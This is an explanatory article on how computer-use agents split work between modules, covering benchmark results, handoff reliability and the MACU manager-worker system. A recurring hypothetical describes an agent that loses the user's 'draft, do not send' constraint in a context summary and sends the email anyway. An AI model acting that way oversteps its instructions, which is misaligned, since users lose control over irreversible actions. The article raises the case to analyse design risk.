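# Coordination, Responsibility and Trust Between the Modules of Computer-Use Agents

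## What a multi-module computer-use agent is

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software, through the screen or through code. A person gives it a goal in plain language, such as filing an expense claim or booking a hotel, and the agent uses programs such as the browser, spreadsheet and file manager to achieve it. In the simplest design, one model takes in screenshots and returns mouse clicks and keystrokes until the job is done. Other designs divide the work, with one part planning, another operating the software and another checking the result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that this division shifts the difficulty of long tasks into the interactions between the parts rather than removing it. How plausible this is depends on what the parts are and how well an undivided agent already handles such tasks.

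### The loop, and what the screen leaves out

All of these agents run the same loop. The agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot, and chooses an action. The computer carries the action out, the screen changes, and the next round begins. Chen and colleagues write the choosing as a policy:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$$

This is the probability that the agent picks action $a_t$ at step $t$, given what it carries over from earlier steps ($h_t$), the current observation ($o_t$), the user's goal ($g$), and the user's constraints on that goal ($c$). In the simplest case, $h_t$ is the history of the agent's observations and actions.

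Suppose a user writes, "Find ten restaurants near the office, put the name, address, phone number and opening hours of each in a spreadsheet, and attach it to an email to Ana; draft, do not send." The filled sheet and the email make up $g$. The last four words are $c$, and Chen and colleagues use them as an example of an instruction that must still hold after dozens of intermediate steps. An action can be as small as one click or as large as a script that writes all forty cells at once. The script saves many steps, but a mistake in it does more damage than a wrong click.

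The observation never covers the whole computer. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) lists what a screenshot leaves out: the file system, background processes, other open tabs, login cookies, and content that changes by itself. In the restaurant task, a restaurant's web page looks the same whether or not the agent has already entered its phone number in the sheet behind the browser window. The agent therefore cannot choose its next action from the screenshot alone and has to rely on $h_t$ for the missing information. It can bring some of the missing state into view with a click, but *Multi-Agent Computer Use* points out that the agent often cannot observe what a later subtask needs once the earlier subtask has ended.

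State can also become outdated while the agent works. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes an expense claim in which the employee's details are in an earlier report and an email arriving halfway through changes what the claim should contain. An agent with only the claim form on its screen can see neither the details nor the email.

### One model with one context

In a single-policy agent, one model with one running context chooses every action. The context is the text and images the model receives at each call. It starts with the user's request, and each round adds a screenshot, the model's written reasoning, the action and whatever a tool or file returned. Tasks on OSWorld, the standard test of such agents, take about 30 steps. On its successor, Yuan and colleagues counted an average of 318 tool calls per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 in its best setting wrote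 about 224,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, not counting the screenshots it received.

A history that long has to be cut, and deciding what a model keeps, summarises or drops is called context management. Old screenshots are usually dropped first, because they are bulky and soon out of date. Older steps are then summarised in a few sentences, such as "seven restaurants entered, three to go". Google used this kind of compaction in its own run of Gemini 4 Argon on the newer benchmark, according to Steel, which keeps a public tracker of results. Other designs store material outside the context and fetch it when it seems relevant. Chen and colleagues cite Synapse, an early system that kept simplified descriptions of the screen and retrieved worked examples of similar tasks.

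The restaurant task shows how the instruction "draft, do not send" can disappear. At step 1 it is in the context. For the next eighty steps the agent reads web pages and fills cells without using it, and a summary made at step 60 will mostly cover that work: which restaurants are done, which site blocked access, where the file is. The summary might describe the remaining work as "finish the table, email it to Ana". At step 90 the mail window is open, and clicking Send is a sensible way to follow the summary. The formula lists $c$ as a separate input, but in a real agent of this type the constraint is a few words in the same text as everything else, so compressing $h_t$ can delete it. Chen and colleagues regard this as more worrying than an agent that gets stuck, because the agent keeps making progress after losing the constraint that should have held it back.

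Keeping the user's first message word for word in every call is an obvious and easy way to prevent a summary from erasing the constraints in it. But this does not preserve constraints the user adds later, such as ruling out restaurants that close on Mondays, and the model may still ignore the first message ninety steps later. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents they tested handled individual actions well but dropped stated constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped checks. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of each agent's activity. These results do not distinguish constraints that a summary erased from those that were still in the context but had no effect, so it is hard to say how much better context management would help.

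### The usual modules

A module is a part of an agent that has its own job, takes its own input and produces output that other parts use. Four kinds are common, and each has a job in the restaurant task.

The planner decides what to do next. It turns the user's request into a list: find ten restaurants, collect four details for each, fill the sheet, save it, prepare the email. A planner that also hands out the items and revises the list as reports come back is a manager. A worker carries out one item. One worker might search the web and return ten names with their details, while a second opens the spreadsheet program and types them in. When the second worker reaches a step such as "click the phone cell in the row for the third restaurant", many systems use a grounder, which takes that phrase and the screenshot and returns a position on the screen. If the grounder is off by one row, the phone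 number goes beside the wrong restaurant. A verifier then looks at the screen, or opens the saved file, and judges whether the step or the task succeeded.

The modules pass the list, the ten names, the position, the file and the verdict to one another in handoffs. Each module works from what it receives, which is much less than the whole history. The design is attractive because the grounder does not need the email and the web worker does not need the spreadsheet's menus. But the worker that opens the mail program receives the instruction "draft, do not send" only if the planner passes it on.

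Few systems match this scheme exactly. CoAct-1, which Chen and colleagues discuss, has a central planner that can assign work either to a part that operates the graphical interface or to one that writes code. UFO separates the choice of application from the choice of action inside it. Koh and colleagues use only a manager and a pool of identical workers. Chen and colleagues divide agents into layers of perception, decision and execution, but warn that real systems often combine planning, memory and checking in one controller. Their layers are a way of analysing an agent and need not correspond to replaceable parts.

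### What counts as a module

Role prompts, tools and independent agents can look like modules but are not. A role prompt tells a model to behave as, for instance, a careful reviewer. If the same model continues in the same context, it has not handed work to another module. A tool, such as a function that saves a file, has an input and an output, but it performs a fixed operation and makes no judgement about the task. A grounder is close to a tool, but it has to interpret descriptions such as "the phone cell in the row for the third restaurant" and can get them wrong. An independent agent has its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A restaurant's booking bot answers questions and may be just as capable as the user's agent, but it works for the restaurant, and its messages are untrusted content, like any other text from outside.

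The workers in Koh and colleagues' system are modules, though a borderline case. They all run on the same underlying model and differ in the instruction the manager wrote for them and the machine state they start from, which makes them resemble one model given different role prompts. But each worker has its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and its own loop of screenshots and actions. When a worker finishes, the manager receives only its final response, its last few screenshots and a list of the files that changed. Information can be lost in this handoff in a way that it can't when one model only changes its tone.

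Workers also resemble tools, because the manager treats each one as a black box. However, a worker chooses a whole series of actions and can misread its instruction. Its only principal is the user, whose wishes reach it through the manager. Two modules that share a model are still separate, but they may well have the same blind spots, which matters when one has to check the other.

### OSWorld and what its success rate measures

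The usual benchmark is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, which has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, some within one application and some across several. When the agent stops, a task-specific script checks the final state of the machine. For the restaurant task, such a script could compare forty cells with the right values and look for an unsent message in the drafts folder. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass. It measures the whole system and does not depend on how the agent reached the final state. A wrong sheet gets the same score whether the planner left out a restaurant or the grounder picked the wrong row.

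The scripts also give wrong verdicts. In July 2025 XLANG Lab fixed faulty tasks that users had reported and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, later reviewed 57 runs on this corrected version that had been scored as failures. They found that 10 of the verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight of these runs the agent had done the task by a route or in a form that the script did not accept, and the other two came from broken tasks. One task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not estimate how many passes were undeserved.

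By spring 2026 several single models had passed the human score of 72.4% on this benchmark. Koh and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.0%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7%. In June, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and R&D World (2026) reported about 85% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Differences of a point or two mean little at this level, given the error rate in the scripts.

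An agent can also score high on end states even when the steps it took were untidy. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and scores progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on that measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### Long tasks, and two kinds of score

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours, and most of them involve several applications. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that pass per task. A restaurant sheet with one wrong phone number would earn nearly full partial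 credit but no credit on the binary measure.

| Model | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's table, top entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with changes to tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Snorkel AI's table | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset of tasks | – | 72.6% |
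| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yuan and colleagues, June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The top entry comes from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* as of November 2026; Snorkel AI is a partner in the benchmark. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are the companies' own, as relayed by Steel. These figures do not support a clear ranking. Snorkel AI's table has a second, unexplained entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.4% and 68.3%. Steel warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may account for the gap. The software around the model also affects results. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks when it could issue one action per step and 20.6% when it could issue several. The top entry may also soon change. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos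 5.2* on 9 November 2026, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google claims a lead in computer use for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Still, full completion at the top roughly doubled between June and November, so the June verdict that agents are far from professional-level work should carry somewhat less weight. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, finishes 44.3% of the tasks and averages 77.7% of the credit over all of them, which means it averages about 60% on the tasks it does not finish. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 in June gives 43%. In June, the hardest part was length. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues plotted completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Results were also weakest where the agent had to recover unstated information, keep track of many items or reconcile sources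 that disagreed.

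## Does splitting an agent remove difficulty or move it?

Chen and colleagues accept that splitting an agent can make complicated workflows tractable, but say the difficulty moves from managing one context to coordination, attribution and trust between components. Their paper surveys other groups' systems and benchmarks, and they describe its framework as a heuristic for organising that literature, not as a causal model. The claim is therefore a synthesis without figures of its own to support it, and testing it would require an explicit argument and evidence from elsewhere.

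### The argument and its two readings

Chen and colleagues leave most of the reasoning implicit, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A single-policy agent has to carry everything that later steps may need in one context, and it becomes less reliable as that context fills up.
2. Dividing the task shortens each context. In the restaurant task, the worker that fills in the spreadsheet never receives the web pages that the phone numbers came from.
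3. Whatever a module needs from another module's context now has to pass through a handoff.
4. Handoffs lose information. They also create decisions that an undivided agent never faces, such as which module gets which item, whether to believe its report, and which module to correct when the sheet comes out wrong.

These premises support the claim that dividing an agent brings new kinds of difficulty, but not the stronger claim that the total difficulty stays the same and only changes location. The total would stay the same only if the loss at the handoffs equaled the gain from shorter contexts, and the premises don't establish the size of either. Chen and colleagues may not intend the stronger claim, since they write elsewhere that gains in capability "often" shift risk between layers. But a designer could easily read "move" in the stronger sense, and would then conclude that division is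 never worth the trouble.

Splitting an agent leaves the dependencies within the task unchanged. The phone numbers have to get from the web pages to the sheet, and the sheet has to get into the email, however many modules take part. But the designer can choose which of these dependencies run between modules. If each worker handles a different restaurant, very few do, because one restaurant's opening hours have no bearing on another's. If one module read each value and another typed it, they would have to hand off all forty values one at a time.

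An undivided agent also differs less from a divided one than the premises suggest. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) treats a single agent that clears its context between parts of a task as a divided system, because it too has to continue from a summary. In the restaurant example, a single agent lost "draft, do not send" in its summary. Both designs therefore have to decide what to carry forward. Division adds the problems of assigning work, judging another module's report and finding the module at fault.

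### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose a task has 40 steps and every step has to succeed. A single-policy agent succeeds at each of the first 20 steps with probability 0.99. As its context fills up, the probability falls to 0.97 for each of the last 20. Its chance of finishing the task is

$$0.99^{20} \times 0.97^{20} \approx 0.445$$

or about 44%. Now suppose that two modules do 20 steps each in a fresh context, so that both stay at 0.99. Before any loss at the handoff between them, their chance of finishing is

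$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.669$$

or about 67%. If the handoff succeeds with probability $q$, the divided agent finishes with probability $0.669q$, so division pays only if

$$q > \frac{0.445}{0.669} \approx 0.665$$

The divided agent would still do slightly better even if the handoff failed a third of the time. With more parts, there are more handoffs, and each must be more reliable for the divided agent to keep its advantage. Four parts of ten steps require three handoffs, and if the shorter contexts bring no further gain, each handoff must succeed more than 87% of the time (the cube root of 0.665). With a handoff after every step, there are 39, and each must succeed about 99% of the time.

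In this example the strong reading holds only if the handoff succeeds exactly 66.5% of the time, and there is no reason to expect that. If the handoff works 90% of the time, the divided agent finishes 60% of its tasks instead of 44%. Some of its failures are now handoff failures, which the undivided agent never has, so part of the difficulty has moved, but the total has fallen. If the handoff works half the time, the divided agent finishes only 33% of its tasks, so dividing it has increased the total difficulty.

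The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the agent can't notice and repair its mistakes. It also assumes that a handoff either works or fails, whereas a real handoff may deliver the file and the ten names but lose one constraint. Still, it identifies the two quantities that matter, which are how much a long context reduces reliability and how much a handoff does.

### Measuring the two costs

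Anchan and Sen turn this comparison into a general model. They write $\varepsilon(c)$ for the chance that a step fails when the context holds $c$ tokens, and define the cost of the step as $-\log(1-\varepsilon(c))$. Taking logarithms allows them to add the costs of steps instead of multiplying probabilities. A single agent's context grows by $k$ tokens per step, so each step costs at least as much as the one before. A divided agent starts again from a note of $s$ tokens and pays a fixed cost $h$ at each handoff. If the cost of a step rises in a straight line with slope $\lambda$, then handing off after every step beats a single agent once the number of steps $L$ satisfies

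$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

The task length at which splitting becomes worthwhile rises when handoffs are less reliable and falls when the context grows faster. In one of the paper's worked examples, splitting is worthwhile from 22 steps if a handoff succeeds about 98% of the time, but only from 52 steps if it succeeds about 95% of the time. Handing off after every step is usually wasteful. For long tasks, the paper's estimate of the best length for each part is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$ steps, which is between four and five in the first example. If accuracy does not fall as the context grows, a single agent does at least as well at every task length.

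They tested the model on a bookkeeping task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to keep a running balance through a series of transactions, some of which cancelled an earlier one and identified it only by a number. The single agent worked through the whole series in one conversation. The divided agent started afresh every five transactions, from a note its predecessor had written. Anchan and Sen ran 100 ledgers at each length and counted those with the right final balance:

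| Transactions | Single agent | Divided agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. The divided agent also processed less input. On ledgers with 100 transactions, it used about 200,000 input tokens per ledger, compared with about 2 million for the single agent. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading, since the same model failed less often on the same ledgers when the work was split into short parts.

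However, the task is unusually easy to divide. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so the designers could require each note to list everything a later part could need: the last twelve transactions, the current balance and any amounts on hold. A manager dividing up an expense claim cannot predict which detail of an old report will matter. The experiment also did not test the model's predicted break-even point of ten transactions, because the shortest ledgers had twenty. The measured loss from a handoff was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

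In a smaller trial relevant to lost constraints, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant text. An instruction at the very top told it to end with an answer line in a set form. Its arithmetic was about as good after 63,000 tokens as after 100, but the share of replies without the answer line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 replies). In 47 of those 51, the number was correct. So a long context can make a model less likely to follow an instruction without making it worse at the task itself. A benchmark that checks only the final number would show no reason to divide the task, but the risk of losing an instruction such as "draft, do not send" might be a good one.

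### Removing a manager and adding a coder

Agent S2, an open-source computer-use agent that pairs a manager with a worker, provides a direct test of splitting an agent. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed the manager and left the planning to the worker. They then added a coding module and named the result Agent S3. They ran all three versions on OSWorld with GPT-5 and a 100-step limit.

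| Version | Success rate | Model calls per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with manager | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 |
| Agent S2, without manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 |
| Agent S3, without manager, with coding module | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 |

Removing the manager raised the success rate by 9.1 points and cut model calls by 43.8%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that current models can keep a short plan in context, which makes a separate planner unnecessary, and that a planner can do harm when its subgoals become stale because the screen has changed since it wrote them. In the restaurant task, the manager might write "copy the phone number from the restaurant's contact page", and the worker might find that the site blocks access. The worker can keep trying, or it can report back and wait for a new instruction. A worker that plans for itself can try a map listing at the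 next step. This explanation is plausible but unmeasured, since we can't tell from the success rates how many of Agent S2's failures came from stale subgoals.

When the worker judges that code would suit the next step, it calls the coding module, which writes and runs short programs for up to 20 steps. The module starts from the instruction and the current screenshot and then reads what its programs print. When it stops, it returns a summary, a list of things to check, and the full record of its code and output. The worker has instructions to open the changed files and check them on the screen before it declares the task done.

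The same experiment gives a reason to remove the manager and a reason to add the coding module. The manager could take no action that the worker couldn't, and on tasks of about 30 steps it had little context to save, yet it still had to hand off its subgoals. The coding module can change forty cells with one script, so a single handoff replaces a long series of clicks, and the worker can check the result by opening the file. The coding module also receives the output of its programs, which a screenshot does not contain. This fits a theorem by Ao and colleagues, discussed by Anchan and Sen, that a network of modules cannot beat an ideal central decision maker with the same information unless some module brings in information from outside.

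The coding module also produced the kind of failure that Chen and colleagues describe. One task was to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one run, the worker did not recognise the coding module's changes, concluded that the module had failed, and started again with the mouse. In other runs, the worker overwrote the module's work. Agent S3 still had the highest success rate of the three versions, which is consistent with the weak reading but not the strong one.

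The 4.7-point gain may come from using code and not from having a separate module write it, since a single-policy agent that ran code within its own context might have gained as much. The result for the manager comes from one model and from fairly short tasks, where Anchan and Sen's model would also predict that frequent handoffs do worse. It does not show whether a manager would help on a task with 300 tool calls.

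### Controlled comparisons on other tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts, tools and computing budget stayed the same, and only the organisation changed. The paper's "agents" are modules in the sense used here. The designs were a single agent, workers that never communicate, workers under a central coordinator, workers that debate with one another, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct exchange between workers.

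| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks through 16 tools) | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% |

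Across all benchmarks and designs, dividing the work changed performance by an average of −0.3% relative to a single agent, but the changes ranged from +80.8% on financial analysis with a central coordinator to −70.0% on PlanCraft with workers that never communicate. This range counts against the strong reading, despite the near-zero average, because if division merely moved a fixed amount of difficulty, every result would be close to zero.

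The traces suggest why the results differ so much. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a stone wall in three turns: it looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the item. The coordinated team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three workers, although the lookup was instant and the inventory was visible to all of them. In the financial tasks, one worker could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then had three useful reports to combine.

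Kim and colleagues also counted errors by type, which comes closest to showing directly whether difficulty moves. Context omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established, occurred at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline and 8.3% under a central coordinator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% under the coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid design. The coordinator therefore removed more omissions than it added coordination failures, yet its overall success rate was 46.3%, about the same as the single agent's 46.6%. The fixed budget is one likely reason, because coordinated teams averaged 27.7 turns per task against 7.2 for single agents and so used much of it on messages. Workers that never communicated had no coordination failures but had the lowest success rate, 37.0%.

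*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is best known for its claim that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold should be treated with some caution because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, and the confidence interval of one includes zero. The interaction term for diminishing returns was also not significant after Kim and colleagues corrected for testing many predictors at once. The threshold did match the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each combination used only 20 tasks.

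*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on questions that require several facts in sequence, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs with the same thinking budget. This held across three model families, except when the experimenters degraded the single agent's use of context beyond a certain point. Anchan and Sen trace the theoretical case to the data processing inequality from information theory. A summary cannot contain more information about the task than the history it summarises, so an agent that makes full use of the history cannot do worse than one that reads only the summary. The exception for degraded context matters because computer-use agents have long histories and use them imperfectly.

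### Whether these results carry over to computer use

None of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks involves operating a screen. Their runs were also short, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, about 2% of what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote per task on OSWorld 2.0. A context that small hardly burdens an agent, so the comparison measures the overhead of coordination well but probably understates the benefit of starting with a fresh context.

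Each screenshot adds many tokens, so the context grows quickly, which favours splitting the agent. But a screen is hard to describe in a note to the next module. A summary can easily leave out the state of a half-finished form, an open dialogue box or a selected range of cells, any of which may matter to that module. In Anchan and Sen's terms, $k$ and $h$ both go up, and the only way to tell which effect is larger is to measure them.

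The finding most likely to carry over to computer use is that the effect of splitting an agent depends on task structure. Filling in a form step by step resembles PlanCraft, since each action depends on the last, and Agent S2 fits that pattern because it improved without its manager. Collecting details of ten restaurants is closer to the financial tasks, and Koh and colleagues' system is designed for this kind of work. The 45% threshold is a weaker guide. Taken literally, it would mean not splitting agents on OSWorld, where single models score far above it, and would give no clear answer on OSWorld 2.0, where the best single model scores just below it.

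### Would stronger models make division unnecessary?

If splitting an agent mainly compensates for poor use of long contexts, better models should need it less. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of multi-agent designs shrank as models improved. OSWorld results suggest the same trend. Agent S3 reached 72.6% when a judge picked the best of ten runs by two models, and within months Claude Opus 4.8 had a reported score of 83.4%.

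In the break-even calculation, a better model that succeeds at each of the last 20 steps with probability 0.98 instead of 0.97 lets the undivided agent finish 55% of its tasks, so a handoff has to succeed 82% of the time to be worth making. If the model succeeds at every step with probability 0.99, even a slightly unreliable handoff makes the result worse. Anchan and Sen likewise predict that each improvement in long-context ability will widen the range of tasks on which a single agent does better.

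The reply is therefore a good one for tasks of fixed length, but users give better models longer tasks. Runs on OSWorld 2.0 are already about ten times as long as those on OSWorld. A model that shows no decline over 30 steps may decline a good deal over 300, and even a small loss per step justifies a handoff if it accumulates over enough steps.

Stronger models can also gain more from being split into modules. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of multi-agent designs depends on the underlying model's reasoning ability, though its evidence comes from mid-sized models on synthetic tasks. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to work through several investors' transactions buried in long price tables. Experts designed a system with separate modules for each investor, directed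 by ordinary program code. Compared with taking the most common answer from several attempts, this system raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but the weaker GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. Giving modules fresh contexts did little for a model that could not do the individual steps. Automatically generated multi-agent designs gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, so the quality of the division mattered as well as the strength of the model.

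Gao and colleagues also kept a role for division. They built a system that passes requests between a single-agent and a multi-agent design, which improved accuracy by 1.1% to 12% and cut costs by up to 20%. Some reasons for dividing an agent are unrelated to memory. Several workers can research restaurants at the same time, and a module that reads unfamiliar web pages can be denied permission to send email. Perfect recall would not give a single model either benefit, because it would still be one process with one set of permissions.

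## Coordination: passing goals, state and files between modules

A divided agent loses less at its handoffs when it coordinates its modules well. Coordination requires deciding which module does what, what to tell each one, and when to change the plan. In the restaurant task, a manager must decide whether one worker researches all ten restaurants or several workers share them. It must also decide whether to tell the worker that opens the mail program "draft, do not send". If a restaurant's site blocks access, the manager must decide whether to try again or choose another restaurant.

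Koh and colleagues leave all three decisions to a single manager in their system, MACU (multi-agent computer use). They also publish the manager's prompts, so readers can follow what each module receives.

### How MACU runs a task

The manager is a language model that cannot click or type on any computer. It receives the user's request and a screenshot of the starting machine, and writes a plan as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a subtask, and an arrow from one node to another means the second needs something the first produces. "Acyclic" means the arrows never form a loop, so subtasks can't end up waiting for each other. Each subtask has a written instruction, a list of the subtasks it depends on and a list of the outputs it should produce.

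In one OSWorld task, similar to the restaurant example, the agent must look up information on five restaurants in Hong Kong on Google Maps and enter it in a spreadsheet. The manager wrote five lookup subtasks with no dependencies between them, a spreadsheet subtask that depended on all five, and a closing report.

The software around the manager then starts every subtask whose inputs are ready, up to four at a time, and gives each one a worker on its own virtual machine. Each worker has its instruction, its own screen and any files the manager attached. It does not receive the user's request or another worker's findings unless the manager copies them into the instruction.

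When a worker reports back, the manager decides whether to change the plan. It can add subtasks, rewrite or remove those that have not started, and cancel those that are running. It cannot change a finished subtask, so it always retries one by adding a new node. The manager can also revise the plan when there is room for another worker, and once during a long-running subtask. Every decision that changes the graph uses one unit of a replanning budget, which Koh and colleagues set at ten.

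A plan may need to change during a run. In one run, the task was to put a document into Times New Roman. The first worker selected the font and reported a warning that the computer did not have it. The manager then added a second subtask to install the font, reopen the document and apply the font again. The manager could not have planned for this at the outset because the starting screenshot did not show that the font was missing.

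Files move between workers separately, through a shared pool. After each subtask, the manager picks which of the worker's new or changed files to keep in the pool. It can attach a file from the pool to a later subtask, and the software copies it to the new worker's machine. If the manager tries to attach a file that is not in the pool, the software logs a warning and starts the worker without it. The worker's instruction does not include the warning, so the worker may have no indication that anything is missing.

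At the end, the manager reads the results of the subtasks that the final node depends on and writes the answer for the user. If the task should leave something on the computer, such as a saved sheet, the manager also picks one of the virtual machines as the final one. It can't merge two machines, so if one holds the finished sheet and another holds the open email, a worker has to get both onto one machine before the run ends.

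### State that a later module cannot look up

A worker in MACU often can't go back to a web page to check a detail such as a phone number, because the page was open on another worker's machine, along with the search filters, the login and the half-completed form. The new worker can sometimes repeat the search, but live websites change, so it may get a different list. The manager therefore has to judge what later subtasks will need, and that information must be copied off the machine before the earlier worker's job ends.

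MACU can pass state on as text, as files or as a whole machine. When it passes a whole machine, a new worker starts from a copy of an earlier worker's machine, including its open tabs, typed text and downloads. Copying the machine preserves the most, since the manager doesn't have to predict which details will matter. But a worker can start from only one earlier machine. If ten workers have each researched a restaurant, the worker filling in the spreadsheet needs at least nine of the results as text or files. When a phone number travels as text, a model can get a digit wrong each time it copies the number, first from the web page into a response, then into the manager's instruction, and finally into a spreadsheet cell.

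Copying a machine also does not copy the online accounts it is logged in to. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that parallel runs can interfere with one another through shared email, cloud storage or shopping carts. If the manager has two workers prepare the email to Ana by different methods, the user may end up with two drafts.

Text can pick up errors as it passes between modules, as happened on a small scale in one of Koh and colleagues' published runs. The task was to find short-haired dogs for adoption on Petfinder. The manager's first instruction asked for dogs that are good with children and cats. A second attempt used a web address that also filtered for dogs good with other dogs. The instruction for the next attempt listed this filter among those "already applied", and a later one still mentioned it, although the address it gave no longer included it. The run did produce a list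 of matching dogs, and the manager had noted early on that the extra filter was not essential. However, a condition could also disappear between handoffs in the same way.

### What MACU gained

Koh and colleagues compared MACU with a single agent on OSWorld and three web benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live websites, WebTailBench-v2 has 609 tasks of less common kinds, and Odysseys has 200 long tasks based on people's real browsing. The single agent and all of MACU's workers used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on two graphics cards. MACU's manager was Qwen3.6-27B in one set of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

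| Benchmark | Single agent | MACU, Qwen as manager | MACU, Opus as manager | Median minutes, single agent | Median minutes, Opus as manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 |

With Opus as manager, the success rate rose on all four benchmarks, but MACU took longer on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench-v2. Koh and colleagues explain that the steps of most Online-Mind2Web tasks have to be done in sequence, so extra workers save little time, while the manager's calls add time. Replanning also took up much of the time on WebTailBench-v2.

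MACU's largest gains came on tasks with independent parts. Success on WebTailBench-v2's price comparisons rose from 3.7% to 33.9%. This supports the earlier conclusion that the effect of splitting a task depends on its structure. But length and difficulty still mattered. On the hard tasks in Odysseys, MACU raised success from 1.8% to only 9.2%.

Opus is a much stronger model than the workers, so some of the improvement could come from its advice rather than from the division of work. The runs with Qwen as its own manager help separate the two effects. On Odysseys, Qwen gained 23.5 points as its own manager and 25.5 with Opus, so the stronger manager added only 2.0. On OSWorld, it gained 1.1 points as its own manager and 4.7 with Opus. The 1.1-point gain is about four tasks out of 369 and could easily be chance.

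Plan size probably explains much of the difference. OSWorld plans began with 2.3 nodes on average, including the final report, so the manager usually gave the whole task to one worker. Dividing the work could therefore help little, and the manager mostly contributed retries and better instructions. Odysseys plans began with 6.0 nodes.

Even on Odysseys, the gain has several possible sources. Besides dividing the task, MACU gives each worker a fresh context, retries failed subtasks and can take more actions in total. More actions alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because when Koh and colleagues plotted success against the number of actions, the single agent stopped improving much earlier. Running workers in parallel does not seem to be the main source either. On an easy subset of Odysseys, MACU succeeded on 53.3% of tasks with one worker at a time and 60.4% with four, while the median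 time fell from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, excluding model response time. The single agent succeeded on 22.2% of the easy tasks in the main runs. This comparison is rough because the set-ups may differ, but it suggests that fresh contexts and retries raised the success rate more than working in parallel did.

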